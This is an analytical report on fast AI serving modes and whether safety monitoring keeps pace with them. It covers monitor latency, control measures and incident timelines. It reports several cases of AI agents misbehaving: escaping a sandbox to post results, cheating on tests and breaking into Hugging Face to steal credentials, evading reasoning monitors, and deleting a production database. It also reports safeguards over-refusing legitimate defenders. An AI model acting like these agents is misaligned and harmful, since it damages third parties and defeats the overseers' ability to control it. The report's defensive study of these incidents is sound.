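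The article sets no maximum output speed, no minimum time for a review and no general limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Its most specific requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a company that uses a fast mode would have to show that its overseers can do all this at the speed the system runs. For example, a stop button would be little use if the agent usually finished before anyone could press it.

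These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the act in 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Ordinary programming isn't on the list, so Article 14 wouldn't cover most of the coding work in these studies, however fast the model runs.

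## Whether automated checks can keep pace

Automated checks avoid the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but they take time to run, and a faster agent does more in that time. Making the agent wait for each check loses some of the speed the customer paid for, while checking actions afterwards means that harm may already be done by the time the check flags it.

### Where the checks sit

Companies can check the prompt, the text as the model generates it, each tool call or the session as a whole.

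A check on the prompt takes the same time at any output speed because it runs before the model starts writing. It delays a single question once, briefly. An agent usually sends a new request after each tool call, so this delay can recur at every step.

Checks on streamed text have to keep up with the model, which produces a token every 19 milliseconds at 54 tokens a second and every 1.3 milliseconds at 750. If a classifier (a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless) runs half a second behind, the user sees 27 unchecked tokens at the lower speed and 375, about half a page, at the higher one. The provider can hold the text back until the classifier has cleared it, but that delays all the text by half a second.

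Activation classifiers are quicker because they inspect the model's internal activity instead of reading its finished text. The model has already done most of the computing they rely on, so the classifiers can be small and fast. In the internal monitoring system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they run at every token.

A check on a tool call runs just before the agent acts, so it is the last chance to prevent harm. Examples include the automated check that replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts and OpenAI's auto-review, which can refuse an action. These checks work only if the agent accepts the refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that started just after auto-review had refused an action. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

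Some harm shows up only over a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI was testing a model that works alone for very long periods, and told it to post one task's results only to Slack, the office messaging service. But the task's own instructions were to post them on GitHub. After an hour of trying, the model got out of its closed test environment and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people working on the same problem had already seen it and used its method.

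That case shows why an after-the-fact check can't always repair the damage, even when the response is quick. A fast mode would also have left less time to notice the attempt. At the 5.6-times overall speedup Cerebras measured on office tasks, the model's hour of trying would have taken about 11 minutes.

### How late an alarm arrives

Suppose an agent generates 1,500 tokens before each action. That takes 28 seconds at 54 tokens a second and 2 seconds at 750. A blocking check that takes three seconds adds 11 per cent to the time per action at the slower speed and 150 per cent at the faster one. If the check instead runs afterwards and raises an alarm 60 seconds after a harmful action, the slower agent will have taken about two more actions and the faster one 30.

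These figures leave out the time that tools take, which is the same at both speeds. Including it gives

step time = (tokens per step ÷ output speed) + tool time

extra time from a blocking check = length of the check ÷ step time

steps taken before an alarm = delay of the alarm ÷ step time

| Tool time per step | Step time at 54 and 750 tokens a second | Extra time from a 3-second blocking check | Steps taken before a 60-second alarm |
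|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 and 2 seconds | 11% and 150% | 2.2 and 30 |
| 4 seconds | 32 and 6 seconds | 9% and 50% | 1.9 and 10 |
| 10 seconds | 38 and 12 seconds | 8% and 25% | 1.6 and 5 |
| 30 seconds | 58 and 32 seconds | 5% and 9% | 1.0 and 1.9 |

The second row is probably the most realistic for office work. Generation took about 88 per cent of the standard time in Cerebras's test, which corresponds to roughly four seconds of other work per step. In that case, the faster agent gets about five times as far as the slower one before the alarm, rather than 14 times. The gap narrows further at the November speeds estimated earlier (67 tokens a second for Standard and 300 for Ultrafast), with the alarm coming 2.3 steps late on Standard and 6.7 on Ultrafast.

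The average time a tool call takes can be misleading, however, because a full set of software tests may run for minutes, while deleting a file or sending a message takes a fraction of a second. A fast agent therefore gets furthest ahead of its monitor during a run of quick actions, some of which are the hardest to undo.

Blocking checks avoid this problem but give the customer less of a speedup for the same price. With four seconds of tool time, the faster agent finishes its steps 5.3 times as fast as the slower one. Adding a three-second check to every step of both agents cuts that to 3.9 times. A company that sells speed therefore has a commercial reason to prefer after-the-fact checks.

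### Shortening the delay

One solution is to run a light classifier on every step and a slower, more thorough one only on the steps that the first one flags. Suppose the light check takes 0.05 seconds and flags 2 per cent of steps for a three-second check. The average delay is then 0.11 seconds per step. For the fast agent with six-second steps, that adds about 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if every step went through the slower check. However, this arrangement misses more harm than the slower check would alone, because anything the light classifier misses never reaches the second one. If each catches 95 per cent of the harmful steps it examines, together they catch only about 90 per cent.

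A small classifier can be as accurate as a much larger one. In a technical report on its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which judge text against a written policy, OpenAI compared a version with 20 billion parameters to one with 120 billion. Both scored 82.9 per cent on one moderation test, using a measure that counts misses and false alarms. On a second test the smaller model scored 79.9 per cent and the larger 79.3. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could do better than either. But these tests measure how well a model can tell whether a piece of text breaks a rule, which is easier than working out where a long series of actions is leading.

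For that harder job, OpenAI has used a monitor that needs much more compute. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company ran GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort to watch its own programming agents. A monitor like this has to generate text before it reaches a verdict, so faster serving speeds it up, as it does the agent. Generating 500 tokens of reasoning takes about nine seconds at 54 tokens a second and less than one second at 750. Reading the agent's output adds comparatively little time.

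Faster monitors cost more to run. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. At that rate, $100 of standard inference needs $20 of monitoring. If fast serving costs three times as much per token, speeding up only the agent raises the total from $120 to $320, and speeding up the monitor as well raises it to $360. The faster monitor would then add an eighth to the bill, which seems affordable for customers already paying a premium for speed.

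A company can also limit blocking checks to consequential actions. If one step in ten is consequential, a three-second check on those steps alone adds 5 per cent to the fast agent's time. However, it is difficult to decide in advance which actions count. OpenAI's monitoring for customers focuses on destructive changes and on the access or transfer of sensitive data. Such a list covers the obvious dangers but would miss a harmful series of ordinary steps, so the company still needs a check on whole sessions.

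Caps on the rate of action limit how far an agent can get before an alarm, whatever its output speed. With a cap of six actions a minute, the standard agent in the example is unaffected, because it takes only about two. The fast agent would take ten, so the cap stretches its average step from six seconds to ten, and an alarm that is a minute late comes after six further actions instead of ten. That is a modest gain for a large loss of speed. A cap that counts only consequential actions works better, because the fast agent takes about one of those a minute. Such a cap doesn't slow ordinary work but still interrupts a sudden burst of deletions, though it can't prevent the harm if the first deletion is the one that matters.

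The rate limits that companies already impose protect the companies' capacity and cover a customer's traffic as a whole, so one agent can act very quickly without reaching them. Anthropic gives fast mode its own limit on tokens per minute, while OpenAI applies a single limit to Standard and Fast requests for the same model. OpenAI also advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. Neither company's guide mentions a cap on actions.

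The best way to keep most of the speed may be to hold an irreversible action for checking while the agent continues with other work. Suppose a fast agent needs 30 steps of six seconds each, or three minutes in all, and one step sends an email to every customer. If the agent has to wait for a 60-second check on that email, the job takes four minutes. If the software holds the email while the agent completes ten unrelated steps, the job still takes three. This saves no time when everything else depends on the email having been sent. If the check rejects the email, the agent may also have to redo work that relied on it being sent.

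Developers can already build such holds. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes asynchronous tool calling, which lets the model continue with other work while the developer's software runs a tool. Because that software controls when the tool runs, it can wait for a check first. The guide also suggests a prompt that tells the model to prepare everything before it deploys a change or publishes a site, "so that user approval is the final step". OpenAI recommends this to avoid interruptions, but it also gives a human or automated reviewer a finished proposal to examine before anything goes live. The same prompt tells the model not to ask permission for reversible tasks, so this review depends on the model correctly judging what it can undo.

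Training a model to refuse harmful requests avoids the delay, because the refusal is part of the model's output and arrives at the same speed. In OpenAI's tests with prompts meant to get round its cybersecurity rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. A provider that stores a model at lower precision to make it faster would have to measure its refusal rate again, since compression can change it.

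### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's internal system combines several of these methods. Activation classifiers pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go immediately to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

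In half an hour, the standard agent in the example (with four seconds of tool time) takes 57 steps and the fast one takes 300. If the alert and the investigation each take the full half hour, the agents take 113 and 600 steps. Faster classifiers would barely reduce these numbers, because people may spend much of the hour deciding what to do. OpenAI designed these 30-minute targets for its own training runs, evaluations and tool use, not for customers' agents, and 30 minutes is the maximum time for an alert, not the usual time.

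OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can automatically pause a session and ask the user to look, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though the company gives no rate, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. They missed a command to shut down every process the model had permission to shut down, which did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI therefore seems to have based the severity rating partly on the outcome and not only on what the model tried to do.

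OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version of this monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce needless interruptions, but it doesn't report how often the monitor stops legitimate work. Ellis reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 system covered tens of millions of programming sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions, or about seven a day for people to review. A fast mode would raise the daily number only if it led to more sessions or longer ones.

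OpenAI also evaluates a model's alignment before staff may use it. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI calls this a "blocking" process. It runs once per model, not at every step an agent takes, so it doesn't slow the agent down later.

Before OpenAI allowed wider internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, it extended its internal controls by building Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in September the company had told two members of the US Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Automatic shutdown would remove the half hour that staff may spend deciding whether to stop an agent, a delay that matters more when the agent is fast. It would also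 interrupt real work at every false alarm.

A monitor has to interpret what it reads correctly as well as quickly. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Faster hardware wouldn't fix this weakness, but it could give the monitor time to examine more of the actions.

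### What runs on customers' agents

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents while they work and can stop the conversation. An action may therefore be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. The guide also recommends human approval for consequential actions. It gives no typical delay for the monitor, so nobody outside the company can say whether the 60 seconds in the example is longer or shorter than the real delay.

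Whether the monitor can stop an agent depends on how the developer built the agent. Automatic stopping works for requests to OpenAI's Responses interface that preserve the conversation in one of three ways, because the monitor can then recognise a continuation and block it. One of the three is the open connection described earlier, which developers adopt to save time, so some of the fastest agents have this protection. For other Responses requests, OpenAI can only send an alert. The monitor doesn't cover a second interface, Chat Completions, which supports Fast mode and has other safety checks. This gap is less serious for agents because GPT-6 Astra can't use OpenAI's tool calling through Chat Completions.

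Even after a successful block, the developer still has to make sure the agent stops. OpenAI's alert can confirm that the block has been registered but not that the agent has stopped, because the developer's software runs the tools. With asynchronous tool calling, several actions may be in progress when the block arrives. The guide tells developers to send no further actions and not to retry automatically. A developer who overlooks these instructions could lose much of the benefit of a quick alert.

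False alarms occur more often per hour with a fast agent. Suppose the monitor wrongly pauses one step in 1,000 and the user takes ten minutes to resolve each pause. A fast agent that takes six seconds per step completes 1,000 steps in 100 minutes, so the pause adds 10 per cent to the running time. A standard agent needs almost nine hours for the same steps, so the pause adds 2 per cent. Both agents do the same amount of work between alarms, but the fast agent's user has to deal with one every couple of hours and may come to regard them as a nuisance.

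What happens next varies by product. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to read the findings and let the agent continue. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is safe. In developers' own software, a stopped conversation can't resume, so even a false alarm means starting again.

OpenAI doesn't publish a false-alarm rate for this system either. The GPT-5.6 system card states that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure doesn't separate real threats from false alarms, so it doesn't measure the safeguards' accuracy. The card also states that the safeguards can hinder legitimate users, and OpenAI lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. When OpenAI released Astra, it warned that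 checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 has tighter limits still, and that OpenAI acknowledges it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

### No separate rules for fast modes

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guide to fast mode mentions extra safety checks for fast requests or exemptions from the usual ones. *Using GPT-6* covers Fast mode, Ultrafast and misalignment monitoring without connecting them. The monitoring guide sorts requests by interface and by how they preserve the conversation, not by speed.

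The simplest interpretation is that the same checks run at every speed, in which case customers don't give up a check when they pay for speed. But the guides don't specify whether OpenAI speeds up the monitor along with the agent, so the checks may not keep pace.

OpenAI's help page describes the monitor only for Astra models, while Ultrafast also runs on Sol. Sol may still be monitored. OpenAI says it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both models, in a passage of the GPT-6.2 system card that Mowshowitz quotes. But a customer on the $200 plan, where Ultrafast works only with Sol, can't tell from the help page whether the monitor covers their agent.

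Companies could publish how many actions an agent typically completes between the first sign of trouble and the stop, at each speed they sell. That figure would be more useful than a delay in seconds because it depends on the speed of both the monitor and the agent.

### When the provider keeps no record

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic says these agreements apply "regardless of speed setting". OpenAI also allows them with fast modes, depending on the model.

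Such an agreement still allows checks while the agent works, but it limits what anyone can find out afterwards. Under zero data retention, OpenAI's alerts may not include a reason, and ChatGPT users whose conversation is stopped by the monitor get no detailed explanation and can't resume it. OpenAI advises them to review the work the agent has already done. The provider also has less material for offline detection, the slower search for misuse that OpenAI uses as a further layer of protection. It can't go back and run a better classifier on conversations it didn't keep.

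The missing record matters more for a fast agent, because the agent will have finished more work by the time an after-the-fact check runs, leaving more to reconstruct. The customer can keep the record instead of the provider. An agent generating text at 750 tokens a second for an hour would produce 2.7 million tokens, or around 11 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. The main drawback is the risk of holding sensitive text, which is often why the customer wanted zero retention.

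OpenAI's alerts include identifiers for the request and the response, so developers can match each alert to their own logs. A company that also stores each response's speed label could count the alerts its agents set off at each speed and the actions they had completed before each stop.

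## Fast models in emergencies: faster repair and faster harm

Containment time, or how long an outage or a break-in lasts, has four parts:

1. Detection: a person or a program notices that something is wrong.
2. Diagnosis: someone works out the cause.
3. Decision: someone with the authority approves a response.
4. Action: engineers carry it out.

A fast mode mainly shortens diagnosis. Suppose a faulty update takes down an online shop. Monitoring software detects the fault after five minutes, engineers using an AI model need 20 minutes to find the cause, a manager takes 15 minutes to approve the fix, and installing it takes another five. The table shows what happens if a fast mode cuts diagnosis to four minutes, and if the company has also approved some responses in advance, such as undoing the latest update.

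| Minutes | Standard | Fast mode | Fast mode with advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Diagnosis | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Decision | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Action | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 29 | 15 |

The fast mode makes diagnosis five times as fast but shortens the outage by only 36 per cent. Advance approval without the fast mode would shorten the outage almost as much, to 31 minutes, with no added token costs.

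Those minutes can still be worth paying for. Er argues that Ultrafast could reduce the downtime that counts against companies' service agreements. A company that promises 99.9 per cent availability can be offline for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, so the 45-minute outage would break that promise and the 29-minute one would not.

Ultrafast mainly helps OpenAI's engineers diagnose the company's own outages. It could also slightly shorten the time between diagnosis and repair by helping them prepare or test a fix, but the engineers still decide what to do. OpenAI's announcement gives no repair times, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

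### What a wrong fix costs

The announcement doesn't say how often the diagnosis is wrong, either. If a fix fails, the engineers have to go through diagnosis, decision and action again. If each fix fails with probability e, independently of the others, then

average containment time = detection + (diagnosis + decision + action) ÷ (1 − e)

With a 20 per cent failure rate, the average time in the example is 55 minutes at standard speed and 35 minutes in fast mode. If fast mode runs the same model, the failure rate stays the same, so the average time is always shorter than at standard speed.

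A smaller, faster model might be wrong more often. If it were as quick as the fast mode and a wrong fix only wasted time, its failure rate could rise to 52 per cent before it lost its advantage over the standard model. That limit falls to 33 per cent if each wrong fix also causes another hour of disruption.

Approval is meant to catch wrong fixes before they do harm. When a company approves responses in advance, nobody will check whether the diagnosis behind them is right, so it should choose responses that are easy to reverse.

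### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, so it ran them without some of their usual safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Most of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

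Two reports published on 26 August reconstruct what happened. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), whose work was organised by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. They found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their answers.

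Times in the table are in UTC. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents. On-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
| 4–6 July | The agents overload an internal store of software packages. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, takes it offline and rebuilds it. |
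| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Start: agents reach the public internet from the rebuilt system. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running at the same time, for unknown reasons. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Containment at Hugging Face: the last recorded action, after the company cuts off access. |
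| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Detection at OpenAI: a monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Containment at OpenAI begins: staff start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | Attribution: OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. It also blocks the test completely. |
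| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the experimental model. |

OpenAI took eleven and a half days, counting from 8 July, to detect the renewed activity, and another five and a half hours to get from the alert to the first stop. Diagnosis, decision and action took up only 2 per cent of the total time, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened it very little.

Those five and a half hours still mattered, because a quicker response could have prevented harm. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

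Identifying the source of the attack depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face sharing information. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered the connection three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled because of the attack.

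### Why it took so long to stop

OpenAI's report doesn't name output speed as a cause of the delay, and the recorded pace of the attack gives little reason to suspect it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days, including 7,677 on the busiest day, 11 July, or about five a minute. A single fast agent with four seconds of tool time per step, as in the earlier example, would take ten actions a minute. The agents also did a lot that Hugging Face couldn't see, so the comparison covers only part of their work.

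The number of agents mattered more. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. When one agent found a way in, hundreds of others stopped their own work and built on what it had found. In a talk quoted by Willison, OpenAI said the agents moved through its own systems so quickly because of their "concurrency and parallelism".

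The attack spread because many agents were working at once, but the main reason nobody stopped it was that people missed or misjudged warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to the test and found that agents were using the package store as a message board, but they made the wrong decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

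The repair of 5 and 6 July shows how a quick fix can fail. OpenAI had a rebuilt package store running within about five and a half hours of opening a security incident, and closed the weakness the agents had used. But the incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied from the new tests started at about 21:00 on 7 July. Some agents were on the internet roughly three hours later, and others soon set up new message boards.

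According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools also picked up signs of the attack, but the company didn't combine those signals or raise their priority in time. The worst of the intrusion happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also ran preliminary tests of auto-review, the check on tool calls described earlier, on records of some of the agents involved, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both findings are OpenAI's own and were made with hindsight. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the safeguards or OpenAI's response, because their agreement with the company excluded those questions.

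Faster agents would have left less time to act on such a warning. The agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling large parts of several groups of servers. If generation took 88 per cent of that time, as in Cerebras's office test, a fast mode with 4.5 times the output speed would have cut the 13 hours to about four. One day's warning would have shrunk to seven and a half hours, which is still longer than the hour OpenAI now allows for an alert and a decision. A working alarm could therefore have prevented the break-in at either speed.

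Luck may have limited the damage. The agents that stopped early on 12 July included all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents a day and a half later.

### How well models helped with the diagnosis

*Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting Hugging Face's security alerts helped the company discover the intrusion. The company says it then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. That comparison is an estimate, not a measurement, but it suggests that models can save much more time in a large investigation than in the 20-minute diagnosis above.

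Thoroughness mattered as well as speed. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had disguised the rest. If Hugging Face had stopped there, most of the stolen credentials could have kept working.

Wijk and colleagues give a more detailed account of the errors. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigators say the job would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI.

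But the model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The model also tended to accept the attacking agents' own explanations for what they did. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain.

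They don't give an overall error rate, and studying why agents misbehaved is in some ways harder than finding the cause of an outage. But they had days to check the model's work and still missed errors, while an engineer during an outage may have only minutes.

The investigation also depended more on total throughput than on output speed. OpenAI eventually let the investigators use 400 million tokens a minute, while one request running at 750 tokens a second generates only 45,000 tokens a minute. Most of the 400 million was probably for reading, but a single request still could have used only a small part of it. For a large investigation, it may therefore be better to pay for many agents at standard speed than for fewer fast ones.

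### Damage in seconds

Some harm is done before anyone can respond. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with the backups stored with it. The agent had run into a problem during a routine task in a test environment and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took 9 seconds, according to a statement by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in the AI Incident Database.

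Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and dates the deletion to Friday 25 April, but that Friday was the 24th.

Most of the details come from Crane, but Railway, which hosted the database, has confirmed the main facts. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway recovered the data and closed the outdated route the agent had used to delete it.

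Output speed made little difference here. A 100-token deletion command takes about two seconds to generate at 54 tokens a second and about a tenth of a second at 750, so a fast mode might have cut the nine seconds to seven. An alarm after a minute would have been too late in both cases. A blocking check on deletions or a backup that the agent could not delete could have prevented the harm.

The Hugging Face agents also did some of their damage within minutes. On 11 July, they obtained the first confidential data three minutes after uploading the file that exposed it. Another 26 minutes later, credentials for Hugging Face's live systems were on their message board, where hundreds of agents could use them. OpenAI's new one-hour limit would have taken effect too late to stop that theft, but it could have stopped much of what followed.

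In the package store outage of 4 July, by contrast, the agents had controlled the store for eight days when the volume of their sustained activity overloaded it. A limit on the total number of requests might have prevented that outage, but it would not have protected PocketOS, where a single request did the damage.

### When both sides are fast

Er's claim that Ultrafast helps security teams contain break-ins is harder to judge when attackers can buy the same speed. The few published timings suggest that defenders are already behind attackers.

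| Side | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Intrusion of 10 May 2026, from entry to theft of a database's contents | Under 1 hour |
| Attacker | Hugging Face, from first command on one machine to control across several groups of servers | Under 13 hours |
| Defender | Hugging Face, from first loss of data to the last recorded action | 58 hours |
| Defender | OpenAI, from the alert on 19 July to the first stop | 5.5 hours |
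| Defender | OpenAI's current limits, from detection to a pause | Up to 1 hour |

The security company Sysdig first described the intrusion of 10 May. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* (2026) relays Sysdig's finding that an AI agent led every stage after the initial entry. This is a second-hand account of a single attack, so it can't show what is typical. But an attacker that quick could finish before a defender who used all of OpenAI's hour.

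Whether speed favours the defender depends on how much of each side's time goes on generating text. Suppose an attacker needs 60 minutes, including 48 in which a model generates text, and the defender needs the 45 minutes from the earlier example. At standard speed the defender wins by 15 minutes. If both sides buy a fast mode that generates text five times as quickly, the attacker needs 22 minutes and the defender 29, so the attacker wins.

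The attacker gains more because only 12 of its 60 minutes are unaffected by the model's speed, compared with 25 for the defender, which are mostly spent waiting for approval. If the defender also approves its response in advance, it needs only 15 minutes and wins again. In this example, Er's claim is therefore true only if the company has already decided what its security team may do without asking.

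Mistakes also tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. A defender who shuts down the wrong system causes an outage, while an attacker whose attempt fails can usually try something else, though each failure may set off an alarm.

The defender also has advantages. It can disconnect a suspicious machine before knowing exactly what is wrong, so containment does not have to wait for a diagnosis. Attackers also have to explore an unfamiliar system. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do. Hugging Face recorded only 1,135 actions on 10 July, the day before the break-in. A defender who notices such exploration gains time that a fast mode could not provide.

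Defenders can also prepare when there is no deadline. The Hugging Face intrusion became much worse because a configuration error had given one shared credential far more power than it should have had. The error was years old, according to noze. A model running at standard speed could have spent months beforehand searching for such errors. OpenAI now recommends that organisations use their own agents to test their defences continuously.

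A defender who can buy a fast model may still be unable to use it. When Hugging Face gave real attack records to commercial models (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards for its test, so the attacking agents faced no such obstacle. The safeguards would normally also slow down criminals who use commercial models.

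Hugging Face finished its analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own servers. This also kept the attack records and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Defenders who switch to one would lose access to services such as Ultrafast, but a self-hosted model can still be fast, as Xiaomi's UltraSpeed shows.

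## Fast models in customer service, voice and shopping

A voice assistant on a helpline has to reply quickly at every turn, because callers who hear silence will soon wonder whether the line has gone dead. A fast mode could let the helpline use a stronger model without making callers wait longer, but it also lets an assistant complete a refund or an order before the customer has had time to reconsider.

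### How long a caller will wait

In informal conversation, the gap between speakers averages only 200 milliseconds, according to CORDIS's *Turn-taking in human communication*. People need 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word and 1,500 to prepare a simple sentence, so they predict how the other person will finish and start preparing early. *Universals and cultural variation in turn taking in conversation* compared ten languages and found that the average gap in each was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. National Geographic's *Pregnant pauses and rapid-fire* reports that the gap ranges from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to about half a second in Danish. It also reports that people take longer to answer "no" or "I don't know", so a caller may hear a slow reply as bad news.

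*Wait for It* (2026) cites an older claim that listeners interpret any gap over 200 milliseconds as hesitation, confusion or disengagement. That can't be a strict limit if 200 milliseconds is the average gap. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial voice systems and found slower average reaction times, from 900 to 1,150 milliseconds.

Tan and colleagues cite research suggesting that a pause of about four seconds can disrupt a conversation. An experiment with spoken virtual agents, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), found that delays reduced people's trust and willingness to continue. Most participants said they would not use the slowest system. A voice agent should therefore aim to reply within about a second and avoid four-second silences.

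People who type are more patient. *Wait for It* reports that mobile users tolerate slow web searches fairly well until the delay passes 7 to 10 seconds. But Tan and colleagues say that web searchers notice delays of more than about a second and prefer the faster of two pages even when the content is identical.

The table applies these deadlines to a model that reasons before it speaks. It assumes that recognising the caller's speech, reaching the first token and starting the voice take half a second in total. In the last row, the agent looks something up three times, using 200 tokens of reasoning and one second of other delay each time.

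| | 54 tokens a second | 300 tokens a second | 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated in one second | 54 | 300 | 750 |
| Tokens available before a one-second deadline | 27 | 150 | 375 |
| Silence if the model reasons for 300 tokens | 6.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Silence if the agent makes three lookups | 14.6 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

At Standard speed, a model that has to answer within a second can write about 20 words of reasoning first. At 750 tokens a second it can write about 280, enough to compare a request with a refund policy. OpenAI suggests that Ultrafast can solve complex problems "without interrupting the conversation", even when the answer takes several steps. In the example, three lookups still cause a silence of more than four seconds, most of it unrelated to output speed, so the agent would have to say something while it worked.

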